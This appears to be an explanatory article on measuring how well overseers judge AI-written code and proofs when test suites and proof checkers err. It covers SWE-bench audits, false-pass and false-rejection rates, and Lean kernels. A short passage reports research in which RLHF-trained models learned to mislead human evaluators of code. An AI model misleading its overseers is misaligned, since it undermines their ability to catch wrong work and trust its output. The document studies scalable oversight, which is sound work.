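# Scoring AI oversight of code and proofs when unit tests and proof checkers are imperfect references

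## What it means to score an overseer against tests or proofs

In an oversight experiment, an AI model writes a program or a proof, and an overseer judges whether it is correct. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a person with a model's help. To measure how well the overseer tells good work from bad, the experimenter compares the overseer's judgment with a reference, which is whatever procedure supplies the "true" answer. The reference is usually a suite of tests for programs, and for mathematics it can be a proof checker, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

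Tests and proof checkers both make errors, and these errors affect the overseer's score. For example, an overseer that spots a bug the tests miss is marked wrong. To judge how good the overseer is, we also need to know how often the reference accepts incorrect work and how often it rejects correct work.

### Experiments on oversight

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It is hard to study because, without a reliable way to judge the work, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gets around this with a design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts work with the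 model to try to get reliable answers, without help from the experts. At the end, the experts evaluate how well the non-experts did.

For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided performance by up to 36 points. The trial was small (four participants' results per task, 100 questions each). In the two later human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more elaborate, structured assistance gave no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

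Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, ran a comparison of this kind on code, with tests in place of the expert's verdict. Non-experts repairing faulty model-written programs produced programs that passed every test 30.0% of the time without help, and 63.3% of the time when a model first split the programs into simpler pieces. Experts working without help succeeded 56.7% of the time. There were only 30 problems, so the gap between the assisted non-experts and the experts is about two problems, and a couple of repaired programs that passed the tests but were still wrong could close it.

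In other experiments, the overseer gives a verdict rather than a repair. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and let them write and run their own tests. After the model was trained on a reward designed to resemble human approval, the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. An error here means a disagreement with the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the overseer was a team of a human contractor and a critic model that points out problems in code. The teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

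In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the overseer is a model weaker than the one whose answers it labels. In one of the three model pairings tested on programming problems, the judge did better when a critic model argued for or against each program, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. An imperfect reference distorts the measurement of this kind of gain, because a critic that finds a real bug the tests miss will lower the judge's measured score.

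### Why there is no answer key

Exact match works for marking multiple-choice questions and the logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used alongside programming, because each has only one right answer. A programming task can have correct solutions that share hardly a line, and a program that differs from a model solution by one character can be wrong. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that measures of similarity to a model solution therefore penalise correct code for being different.

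A theorem can also be proved in very different ways. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a contribution to Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, whose author rebuilt a result that the library already contained. The version that Mathlib eventually accepted takes one line. Comparing the two texts would not show that they prove the same thing, so experimenters run the program or check the proof instead.

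### How a test suite reaches a verdict

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares what happens with what should happen. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects, turns a set of such tests into a verdict. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains:

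- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken something unrelated.

The patch must pass every test in both groups, and the model sees none of the tests. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the builders of SWE-bench ran the tests to confirm the fail-then-pass pattern before admitting a task.

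Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an example of an error such a test can catch in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. An issue in Django, a web framework, concerned a lookup that should refuse any value other than true or false. A coding agent wrote a patch, with its own test, that refused any value "not in (True, False)". But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. The official FAIL_TO_PASS test failed, though a reader could easily have approved the patch.

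### How a proof assistant reaches a verdict

Using a proof assistant such as Lean requires a formal statement and a proof. The formal statement is the claim written in Lean's own language, for example that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. People and models usually write the proof with tactics, commands that fill in many small steps automatically. Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but each one has to produce a fully detailed piece of proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. As The Lean Language Reference explains, the kernel does nothing except check such proofs, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. Lean's designers kept the kernel small and separate to make the whole system easier to trust, according to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to its workings.

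*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) cuts the proof out of the model's answer and attaches it to the formal statement in its dataset, so the model can't substitute an easier theorem. It also rejects answers containing "sorry" or "admit", placeholders that let an unfinished proof compile. Lean then establishes that the formal statement has a proof. As *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference warns, this doesn't show that the statement is the one intended.

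### Three meanings of "correct"

Before counting a reference's mistakes, the experimenter has to decide what would count as one. People use "correct" in at least three ways.

A program *meets the stated requirement* if it does what the written request asks on every input the request covers, including untested inputs. A proof meets it if it establishes the claim as originally stated.

*It does what the requester wanted.* Someone may ask for the average of a list and forget to mention that an empty list should give zero. A program that crashes on an empty list arguably meets the request as stated, but it doesn't do what the person wanted. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this wider standard. Its non-expert users cannot fully specify the software they want, and an expert who did not help produce the software assesses it against the users' intent.

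One standard for a patch or proof is whether a maintainer would accept it. Maintainers, the people who look after a shared body of code or mathematics, also care about readability, house style and duplication. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The AI-written patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

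Some of the maintainers' objections in METR's study were that a patch did not fix the issue or broke other code, and these point to wrong programs. Other objections concerned only the quality of the code, and a clumsy program can still meet its requirement, so METR's result does not show that half of all passes are false. Similarly, in mathematics, Caldwell collected 218 cases in which Mathlib's reviewers sent a contribution back before accepting a revised version, but the reviewers' standards cover matters such as naming and reuse that have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

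From here on, "correct" on its own means that the work meets the stated requirement. The other two standards are legitimate, but each gives different error rates for the same tests.

### The four possible outcomes

A program or proof is either correct or wrong, and the reference either accepts or rejects it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. All the correct programs pass the tests, but so do 100 of the wrong ones.

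| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 600 | 0 (false rejections) | 600 |
| Wrong programs | 100 (false passes) | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Four quantities describe the table:

- a, the acceptance rate of correct work, is the share of correct work that the reference accepts: 600/600 = 1.
- b, the false-pass rate, is the share of wrong work that the reference accepts: 100/400 = 0.25.
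- θ, the true rate, is the share of all the work that is correct: 600/1,000 = 0.60.
- p, the observed pass rate, is the share of all the work that the reference accepts: 700/1,000 = 0.70.

These quantities are related by the equation p = aθ + b(1 − θ), which here gives 1 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. An experimenter normally sees only the bottom row of the table. The model appears to be right 70% of the time, and the experimenter can't tell from that number that the true rate is 60%. An overseer who judged all 1,000 programs perfectly would disagree with the tests on 100 of them and score 90%.

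The wrong share of passes is the fraction of accepted work that is wrong. Unlike b, it depends on how much of the work was wrong to begin with. In the example it is 100/700, or about 14%. If the same tests are run on 1,000 programs from a weaker model that gets only 100 right, they will pass those 100 plus a quarter of the other 900, which is 225. Then 225 of the 325 passes, or about 69%, are wrong, though b is still 0.25.

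The term "false positive" is best avoided because its meaning varies. Elasky and colleagues use it for a judge who endorses a wrong answer, while OpenAI uses it for sound tasks that it discarded when screening SWE-bench.

### One-sided references, and how far to trust them

If every test in a suite checks something the requirement asks for, a single failure proves that the program is wrong, and a = 1, as in the running example. A pass is much weaker evidence, because most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could test.

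An ideal proof checker errs in the opposite direction from tests. If the formal statement means what the original claim meant and the kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof establishes that the claim is true, so b = 0. Failing to find a proof is only weak evidence that the claim is false. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* allowed models up to 32 attempts per theorem, and a theorem still unproved after all 32 may be true but hard to prove. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are true and a model finds proofs for 450 of those 600. Then a = 0.75, b = 0 and p = 0.45, so the pass rate understates the share of true claims, whereas the tests overstated the share of correct programs.

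This assumes the overseer is judging claims. If the question is only whether a given formal proof establishes a given formal statement, the kernel's result is close to final whether it accepts or rejects the proof, so there is little to correct.

In practice, neither tests nor proofs are perfect references. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tests should verify the required behaviour in full, ignore unimportant details of how the program achieves it, and resist shortcuts. Real suites accept some incorrect programs. Crupi and colleagues found that an empty function passed all the tests for 9 of 230 Java problems. Suites also reject some correct programs, partly because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes, developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change and not every possible solution. With proofs,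 people sometimes mistranslate claims into formal statements, and checkers have had bugs.

Guo and colleagues measured how far a weak set of tests can fall short of an ideal one. They had a model write a new test for each patch, kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code, and compared its verdicts with those of the official tests. They found that 82% of the patches that failed the new test were defective, and only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. They conclude that a failure can support rejecting a patch, but a single pass cannot establish that the patch is correct. However, 74% of all the patches in the set were defective. If the patches that received a usable test were representative of the whole set, a failure raised the chance of a defect only from about 74% to 82%, and a pass raised the chance of an acceptable patch from about 26% to 30%. The sample is small, since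 the automatic checks decided at most 36 of 121 cases, but the results support the warning about passes better than the claim about failures.

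## Estimate how many wrong programs pass the tests

A test suite accepts a wrong program when none of its tests triggers the bug. The chance of this depends mostly on how many inputs trigger it. If a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction r of its possible inputs, one test on a randomly drawn input misses the bug with probability 1 − r, and k such tests all miss it with probability (1 − r)^k.

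If a bug shows on one input in a hundred (r = 0.01), ten tests miss it 90% of the time and 800 tests miss it 0.03% of the time. If it shows on one input in a million, even 800 tests miss it 99.92% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching a bug needs about 3/r random inputs, which is 300 for the first bug and three million for the second.

The false-pass rate b is the average of these probabilities over all wrong programs. If half of a model's wrong programs fail on one input in ten and the other half on one input in a thousand, ten tests give b = 0.67. With 800 tests, b is still 0.22, and almost all the wrong programs that pass are from the second half.

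The formula explains why bugs survive, but it can't be used to calculate b for a real suite because nobody chooses test inputs entirely at random. A single test with an empty list will catch a bug that affects only empty lists, while hundreds of tests on one kind of input can miss a bug that shows on every other kind. The formula also assumes that a test fails whenever the program gives a wrong answer.

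### Untested code and unchecked results

Sometimes a bug escapes because no test runs the faulty code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case in Django where the developers' tests check only what escape() returns. The fix also affects urlize(), a downstream function that processes web addresses. No test runs urlize(), so a patch that leaves it broken still passes.

Testers can find gaps like this by measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. High coverage is not enough, because a test can run a line without checking the result. Tests check results with assertions, which compare the actual result with the expected one. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out that a suite can reach 100% line coverage without a single meaningful assertion.

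Mutation testing can reveal gaps in a test suite. The tester plants small bugs in a correct program, for instance by changing "<" to "<=", and counts how many make a test fail. If no test fails, the tests either don't check the affected result or don't include an input that exposes the bug. The share of planted bugs that go uncaught may differ from b, because b concerns the mistakes that models make, which may be easier or harder to catch than a swapped symbol.

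### Adding inputs and comparing with a reference solution

One way to find false passes is to run the passing programs on many more inputs. Each input needs a correct answer, which a reference solution, a program believed to be correct, can supply automatically.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, estimated how many wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their system, EvalPlus, asked ChatGPT for about 30 varied inputs per task. It then automatically altered those inputs, for example by removing an item from a list or adding one to a number, which raised the average to 764.1 tests per task. EvalPlus ran each model-written program and the reference solution on the same inputs and counted any difference as a failure. For 83 tasks, the researchers also specified which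 inputs were valid, so that no program would fail because of an input the task didn't cover.

The tested models are now old, but their scores fell a lot on the larger test suite. GPT-4's pass rate dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 tasks to 125. In one false pass, ChatGPT had to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but the original tests happened not to expose the mistake. The ranking also changed, because two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the larger suite.

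The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues tried to shrink the full suite while still catching as many wrong programs. When they kept just enough tests to preserve branch coverage, about 11 per task, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so most of the wrong programs that the full suite had caught passed again. When they instead kept tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, about 14 per task, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its score on the full suite.

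This method depends on a correct reference solution, but 18 of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval (11%) had defects. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One, intended to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because it lacked a pair of brackets. Tests generated from that solution would have failed correct programs and passed programs with the same mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before scoring any models.

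### Writing new tests for real repositories

Altering inputs works well for short functions that take a number or a list. But a patch to a large project may affect several files, and a test may need a database or a particular set of objects before it can run. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o choose where in the project new tests belonged and write them. They ran the tests on both the developers' patch and the AI-written patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

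In one example, a plotting library had to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test removed values from both x and y. The new test removed a value from x only, and an AI-written patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

The researchers applied the method to two subsets of SWE-bench: Lite, which has 300 tasks, and Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after OpenAI had developers screen the benchmark. They found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Some were found by fixing the program that reads SWE-bench's results from a text log, rather than by adding tests. The program made mistakes when an entry ran over two lines, and in one case it recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues found 77 of the 169 wrong patches in Verified only after they repaired it. An audit of a test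 suite should therefore also check the software around the tests.

Yu and colleagues also report that 28.4% of passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong, but these percentages cover only the tasks whose tests they had already found inadequate (23 in Lite and 26 in Verified). The share across all tasks must be much lower, unless the new tests also missed many wrong patches in the remaining tasks.

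### Looking for differences from the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches that three coding tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, so a patch can pass even if it causes failures in other test files. The researchers first ran all the developers' test files, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own fix passed.

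They then had a model compare each patch with the developers' fix and write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to rule out tests that fail at random. They found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. On 133 of the patches, the targeted method found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. Finding no false passes may just mean that the search was weak.

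A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can still be correct, for example when the issue does not say how to handle the input on which they differ. Wang and colleagues therefore read 77 of the patches with differences and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 impossible to decide from the issue and the code. One of the wrong patches was for a bug in which a mathematics library reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch switched off the check in that situation, so the library also accepted coordinates that were in fact imaginary.

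Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. The estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is wide mainly because some issues are vague, so running more tests would not narrow it much until someone decided what each issue required.

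### Planting wrong patches and writing tests to catch them

Boxi Yu, who led the work on UTBoost, later led a more aggressive search for wrong patches that pass the tests, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The team strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages, then re-ran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the public leaderboard.

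The first stage adds tests for code that no existing test runs. A model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, reads the issue, the developers' patch and the original tests, and then writes more tests. It reviews the new tests and loosens any requirements that only the developers' patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines affect the changed lines or depend on them within the same function or class. If the tests still don't run some of those lines, the model writes tests that do.

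The second stage targets bugs that the tests miss even though they run the faulty code. For each task, the model writes up to two patches that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the developers' patch. On a sample of 100, the models' labels agreed with human labels 98% of the time. If a wrong patch passes the first-stage tests, the model writes a new test to catch it. If a patch that behaves correctly fails, the model loosens whichever test rejected it.

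One planted patch was for a program that reads astronomy data files, in which "NO" marks a missing value. The program should accept any mix of upper and lower case, but the patch accepted only "NO" and "no". It passed because the original tests tried only those two spellings.

Yu and colleagues found similar mistakes in the agents' real patches. One Django task changed how the framework gives a database password to another program. The password goes in an environment variable, which must be text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a number as the password. The original test had already run the faulty line and checked its result, so higher coverage would not have exposed the mistake.

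It is debatable whether all 25 patches fail the stated requirement. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request for the change in method, with no mention of passwords that aren't text. Other cases are clearer. In a different Django issue, a "Save as new" button was supposed to depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. One agent's patch required both, so it hid the button from people who should have seen it.

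### What the stronger tests found

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. They rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first.

All 30 agents changed rank, though seven moved by only one place. Their scores fell by 10.6 to 18.4 percentage points, so subtracting the average fall of 14.6 points from every score would not have produced the right order.

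Most of the effect came from the initial extra tests that GPT-5 wrote, which lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding tests for unrun lines brought the fall to 11.3 points, and the planted patches brought it to 14.6. The whole procedure cost about $2.50 per task, which is affordable for most oversight experiments on a benchmark of this size.

Yu and colleagues also tried 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and the average score fell by 16.5 points. They chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which tends to make the drop larger than it would be across the whole benchmark. Still, the result doesn't suggest that harder tasks have better tests.

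Overly strict tests would inflate all these figures. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to incidental details of the developers' patch. One test limited a piece of output to 42 characters, a number the developers had chosen but the issue never mentioned. The researchers corrected or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the passing patches.

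Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But this is the share of tasks that had a bad new test, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, and the share of correct patches that the new tests reject is a different quantity. The other checks do not settle it either. The researchers read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they were sorting errors into types, and none of their categories was for a correct patch. (The shares in Yu and colleagues' conference slides are 46% and 29%.)

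The second stage loosens tests that reject correct planted patches, but the model's task was to write wrong patches, so it produced correct ones only by accident. The example Yu and colleagues print differs from the developers' patch only by a missing comment, so it cannot reveal that a test is too strict. The 19.8% figure is therefore good evidence that many passing patches are wrong, but some of the patches counted as wrong may be correct.

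### A benchmark with far fewer false passes

False passes were much rarer in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), where models repair programs with planted bugs. Experts read 100 patches that had passed the tests and found none wrong. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

In a further check, the researchers took 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-contest site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.7%. These patches came only from contest-style problems, so the result is weak evidence about the repository tasks in the same benchmark.

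*Precise Debugging Benchmark* offers a plausible reason for the low rate. A debugging model starts from a nearly correct program, so the tests only have to catch mistakes in a few lines, whereas a model writing from scratch can make mistakes anywhere. The paper cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs written from scratch for the same family of contest problems. The four rejected patches also rewrote more of the program than the accepted ones, though four is too few to show much.

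The tests themselves probably matter too. Contest organisers write tests to eliminate wrong solutions, while SWE-bench tests come from developers who were checking one particular fix. An experimenter should not borrow an error rate from a benchmark with a different kind of task or test.

### The false-pass rate and the wrong share of passes

Every percentage of wrong patches given so far is a share of the patches that passed. The false-pass rate b divides the same number of wrong passes by a different total, so it can be very different even for the same patches.

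The top agent in SWE-ABS passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks and the stronger tests on 311. If both sets of tests are right whenever they reject a patch, then 83 of the patches that passed the original tests were wrong, and the original tests correctly rejected the agent's patches for the other 106 tasks.

- The wrong share of passes is 83/394, or 21%. In percentage points of the score, it is 16.6 out of 78.8.
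- The false-pass rate b is 83/(83 + 106), or 44%. In percentage points, it is 16.6 out of 37.8.

About 21% of this agent's passing patches were wrong, but the original tests accepted almost half of its wrong patches. The second rate is b in the equation p = aθ + b(1 − θ). An experimenter who used 21% for b would correct the pass rate by far too little.

If w is the share of passing programs that are wrong and p is the observed pass rate, then wrong programs that pass make up wp of all programs. If the tests reject no correct programs, the rejected programs, 1 − p of the total, are all wrong. The share of wrong programs that pass is therefore b = wp/(wp + 1 − p). For the top agent, this is 0.166/(0.166 + 0.212) = 0.44.

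The table applies this formula to the studies that report enough to use it.

| Study | Passing work examined | Wrong share of passes | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 on HumanEval, 145 passes | 14% | 51% |
| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost) | 584 passes on 26 under-tested tasks | 16% | not enough information |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passes by three tools | about 11% | about 13% |
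| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 passes by 30 agents | 20% | 36% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 passes that differ from the reference solution | 1.9% | not enough information |

None of these studies reports b. Liu and colleagues report the fall in scores, and the other studies report the share of passes that are wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* calls its share, 1.85%, a "false-positive rate".

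The value of b also depends on which model wrote the programs. Yu and colleagues re-scored GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, on the same 500 tasks, and its score fell from 23.2% to 16.8%. Its passing patches were wrong 28% of the time, not far from the top agent's 21%, but its b was only 8%, against 44% for the top agent. A likely explanation is that most of the weaker model's wrong patches don't work at all, so almost any test will reject them, while the stronger agent's wrong patches tend to be nearly correct. A value of b measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

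Measuring b directly requires a set of programs already known to be wrong, so that the ones that pass can be counted. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect patches for each task to judge test suites this way. It leaves out tasks whose official tests were weak and tasks that were easy to write tests for, so rates measured on it may not hold for ordinary tasks. The planted patches in SWE-ABS are unsuitable for measuring b because the model wrote them specifically to pass the original tests, which puts the original suite's false-pass rate on them close to 100%.

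### Why a stronger suite gives only a lower bound

If the stronger suite rejects no correct patches, every patch it newly rejects is a false pass. The number found is then a minimum, because some wrong patches may pass both suites and go uncounted. If another 20 of the top agent's 311 surviving patches were wrong, the wrong share of its passes would rise from 21% to 26%, and b would rise from 44% to 49%.

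A minimum can be far below the true count. Yu and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on the same 11,041 patches and found that they rejected 105, slightly under 1%. The SWE-ABS tests rejected about twenty times as many. Anyone who took the UTBoost figure as the full count would have concluded that false passes hardly mattered.

Model-written tests can miss most of the bugs they are meant to find. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), suites written by language models caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even after the researchers had corrected the tests and supplied inputs that trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. If a stronger suite caught only 30% of the false passes, the true number would be more than three times the number found. SWE-ABS may do better, because its model is given the developers' patch,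 but nobody knows how many of the surviving patches are wrong.

If the stronger suite rejects some correct work, its count of wrong patches is no longer a lower bound. If one in ten of the 2,184 rejected patches were correct, the confirmed wrong share of passes would drop from 19.8% to 17.8%, and the true share could be higher or lower than the reported one. Experts can check for wrongly rejected patches by reading a random sample of the new rejections, as Wang and colleagues did with the patches that behaved differently. Bugs that both suites miss are harder to count, and estimating them requires an assumption about how often the two suites tend to miss the same bugs.

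## Estimate how many correct programs the tests reject

If a failed test always proves a program wrong, the tests accept every correct program and a = 1. Experimenters often assume this without checking it. For example, METR (2026) counted every patch that failed SWE-bench Verified's tests as one that a maintainer would reject, partly because people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that many unfair tests survived that screening.

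A false rejection lowers the score of the model that wrote the program. In an oversight experiment, it also counts against an overseer who rightly approved the program.

### Why correct programs fail

Some tests depend on a name that the programmer had no way of knowing. One SWE-bench task asks for a change to pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show the types declared in the code. The developers' solution happened to add a function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions don't have this function, so the tests stop with an import error before checking anything. Tests that require exact error messages or output formats cause the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the 300 tasks left out information that a solver needed,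 such as required names or exact strings.

Other tests check behaviour that the task never mentions. The developers of sympy, a mathematics library, made one change that fixed three issues affecting the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (2026) identifies 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the developers' change resolved several issues but the task specified only one.

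Sometimes the expected answer is wrong or contradicts the task description. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had coding agents rebuild engineering software from written specifications. One of their graders required events in a log to appear one cycle later than in the specification's worked example. The researchers had produced the expected answers with their own reference program, so running that program through the grader could not reveal the mistake. Another grader required currency figures to include a scale factor that the specification never defined.

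The researchers logged 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The true ratio may be less lopsided, because people tend to investigate surprising failures but usually don't investigate passes.

Finally, a correct program can fail because of the machine it runs on. A test may work on Linux but not on Windows, or need a particular version of Python. Time limits also cause failures when a program's running time is close to the limit and varies between runs.

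### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that remained. It chose these 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged.

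They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 26, the tests checked behaviour the description left out, as in the sympy task. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is the share of audited problems that were flawed, and OpenAI audited only problems that its model tended to fail. Vaughan (2026), in *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis*, misreports it as the share of failed tests that were flawed. A problem whose tests reject most correct solutions is very likely to end up in a sample like OpenAI's. If the 362 unaudited problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%.

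That is a minimum, because a model can consistently pass an unfair test if it remembers the developers' fix from its training. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The value of a therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, because a model that has seen the developers' fix is more likely to write its solution in the form the tests expect.

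*PAIChecker* covers all 500 tasks and reports a mismatch between the issue and the developers' change in 68 of them (13.6%). This is consistent with OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% because the two audits checked for different faults. Some of the 68 were counted because the developers' own fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, by Vaughan's dating, after checking the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

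- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures may be too low.

Some of the broken tasks have the opposite problem: their tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the broken share of the benchmark is 23.3% and 24.7%, respectively. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks risk rejecting correct work, and most of the gap between their totals comes from how many tasks they counted as having weak tests.

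### A share of broken tasks is not a false-rejection rate

Suppose the tests are too strict on 25 of 100 tasks, and a model's correct programs are spread evenly over all 100. If the strict tests reject every correct program, the share of correct programs accepted across all tasks is a = 0.75. If they reject one in five, a = 0.95. The SWE-bench audits count tasks with overly strict tests rather than the correct programs those tests reject, so they can't distinguish these cases.

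Models pass many of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. At most 30 of those can be on tasks whose main fault was weak tests, so at least 26 were on tasks that the reviewers had marked down for faults that can make correct solutions fail.

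*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of evidence to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two AI models audited 2,265 tasks and could call a task's tests too strict only after producing an alternative fix and showing that the tests rejected it. They reached that verdict on 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed it on 963. The models also judged whether each alternative was reasonable. One rejected alternative was enough to count a task, so the tests could be too strict on nearly half the tasks and still reject few ordinary correct solutions.

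Measuring *a* directly requires counting programs, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did for security tests in *AuraForge*. They took 2,450 agent-written programs that had passed the ordinary tests and ran two sets of security tests on each, one written by people and one by a model. The two sets agreed on 93% of the programs, and the researchers treated the shared verdict as correct. They tested the security of the other 179 by attacking the code, and checked the rulings by hand.

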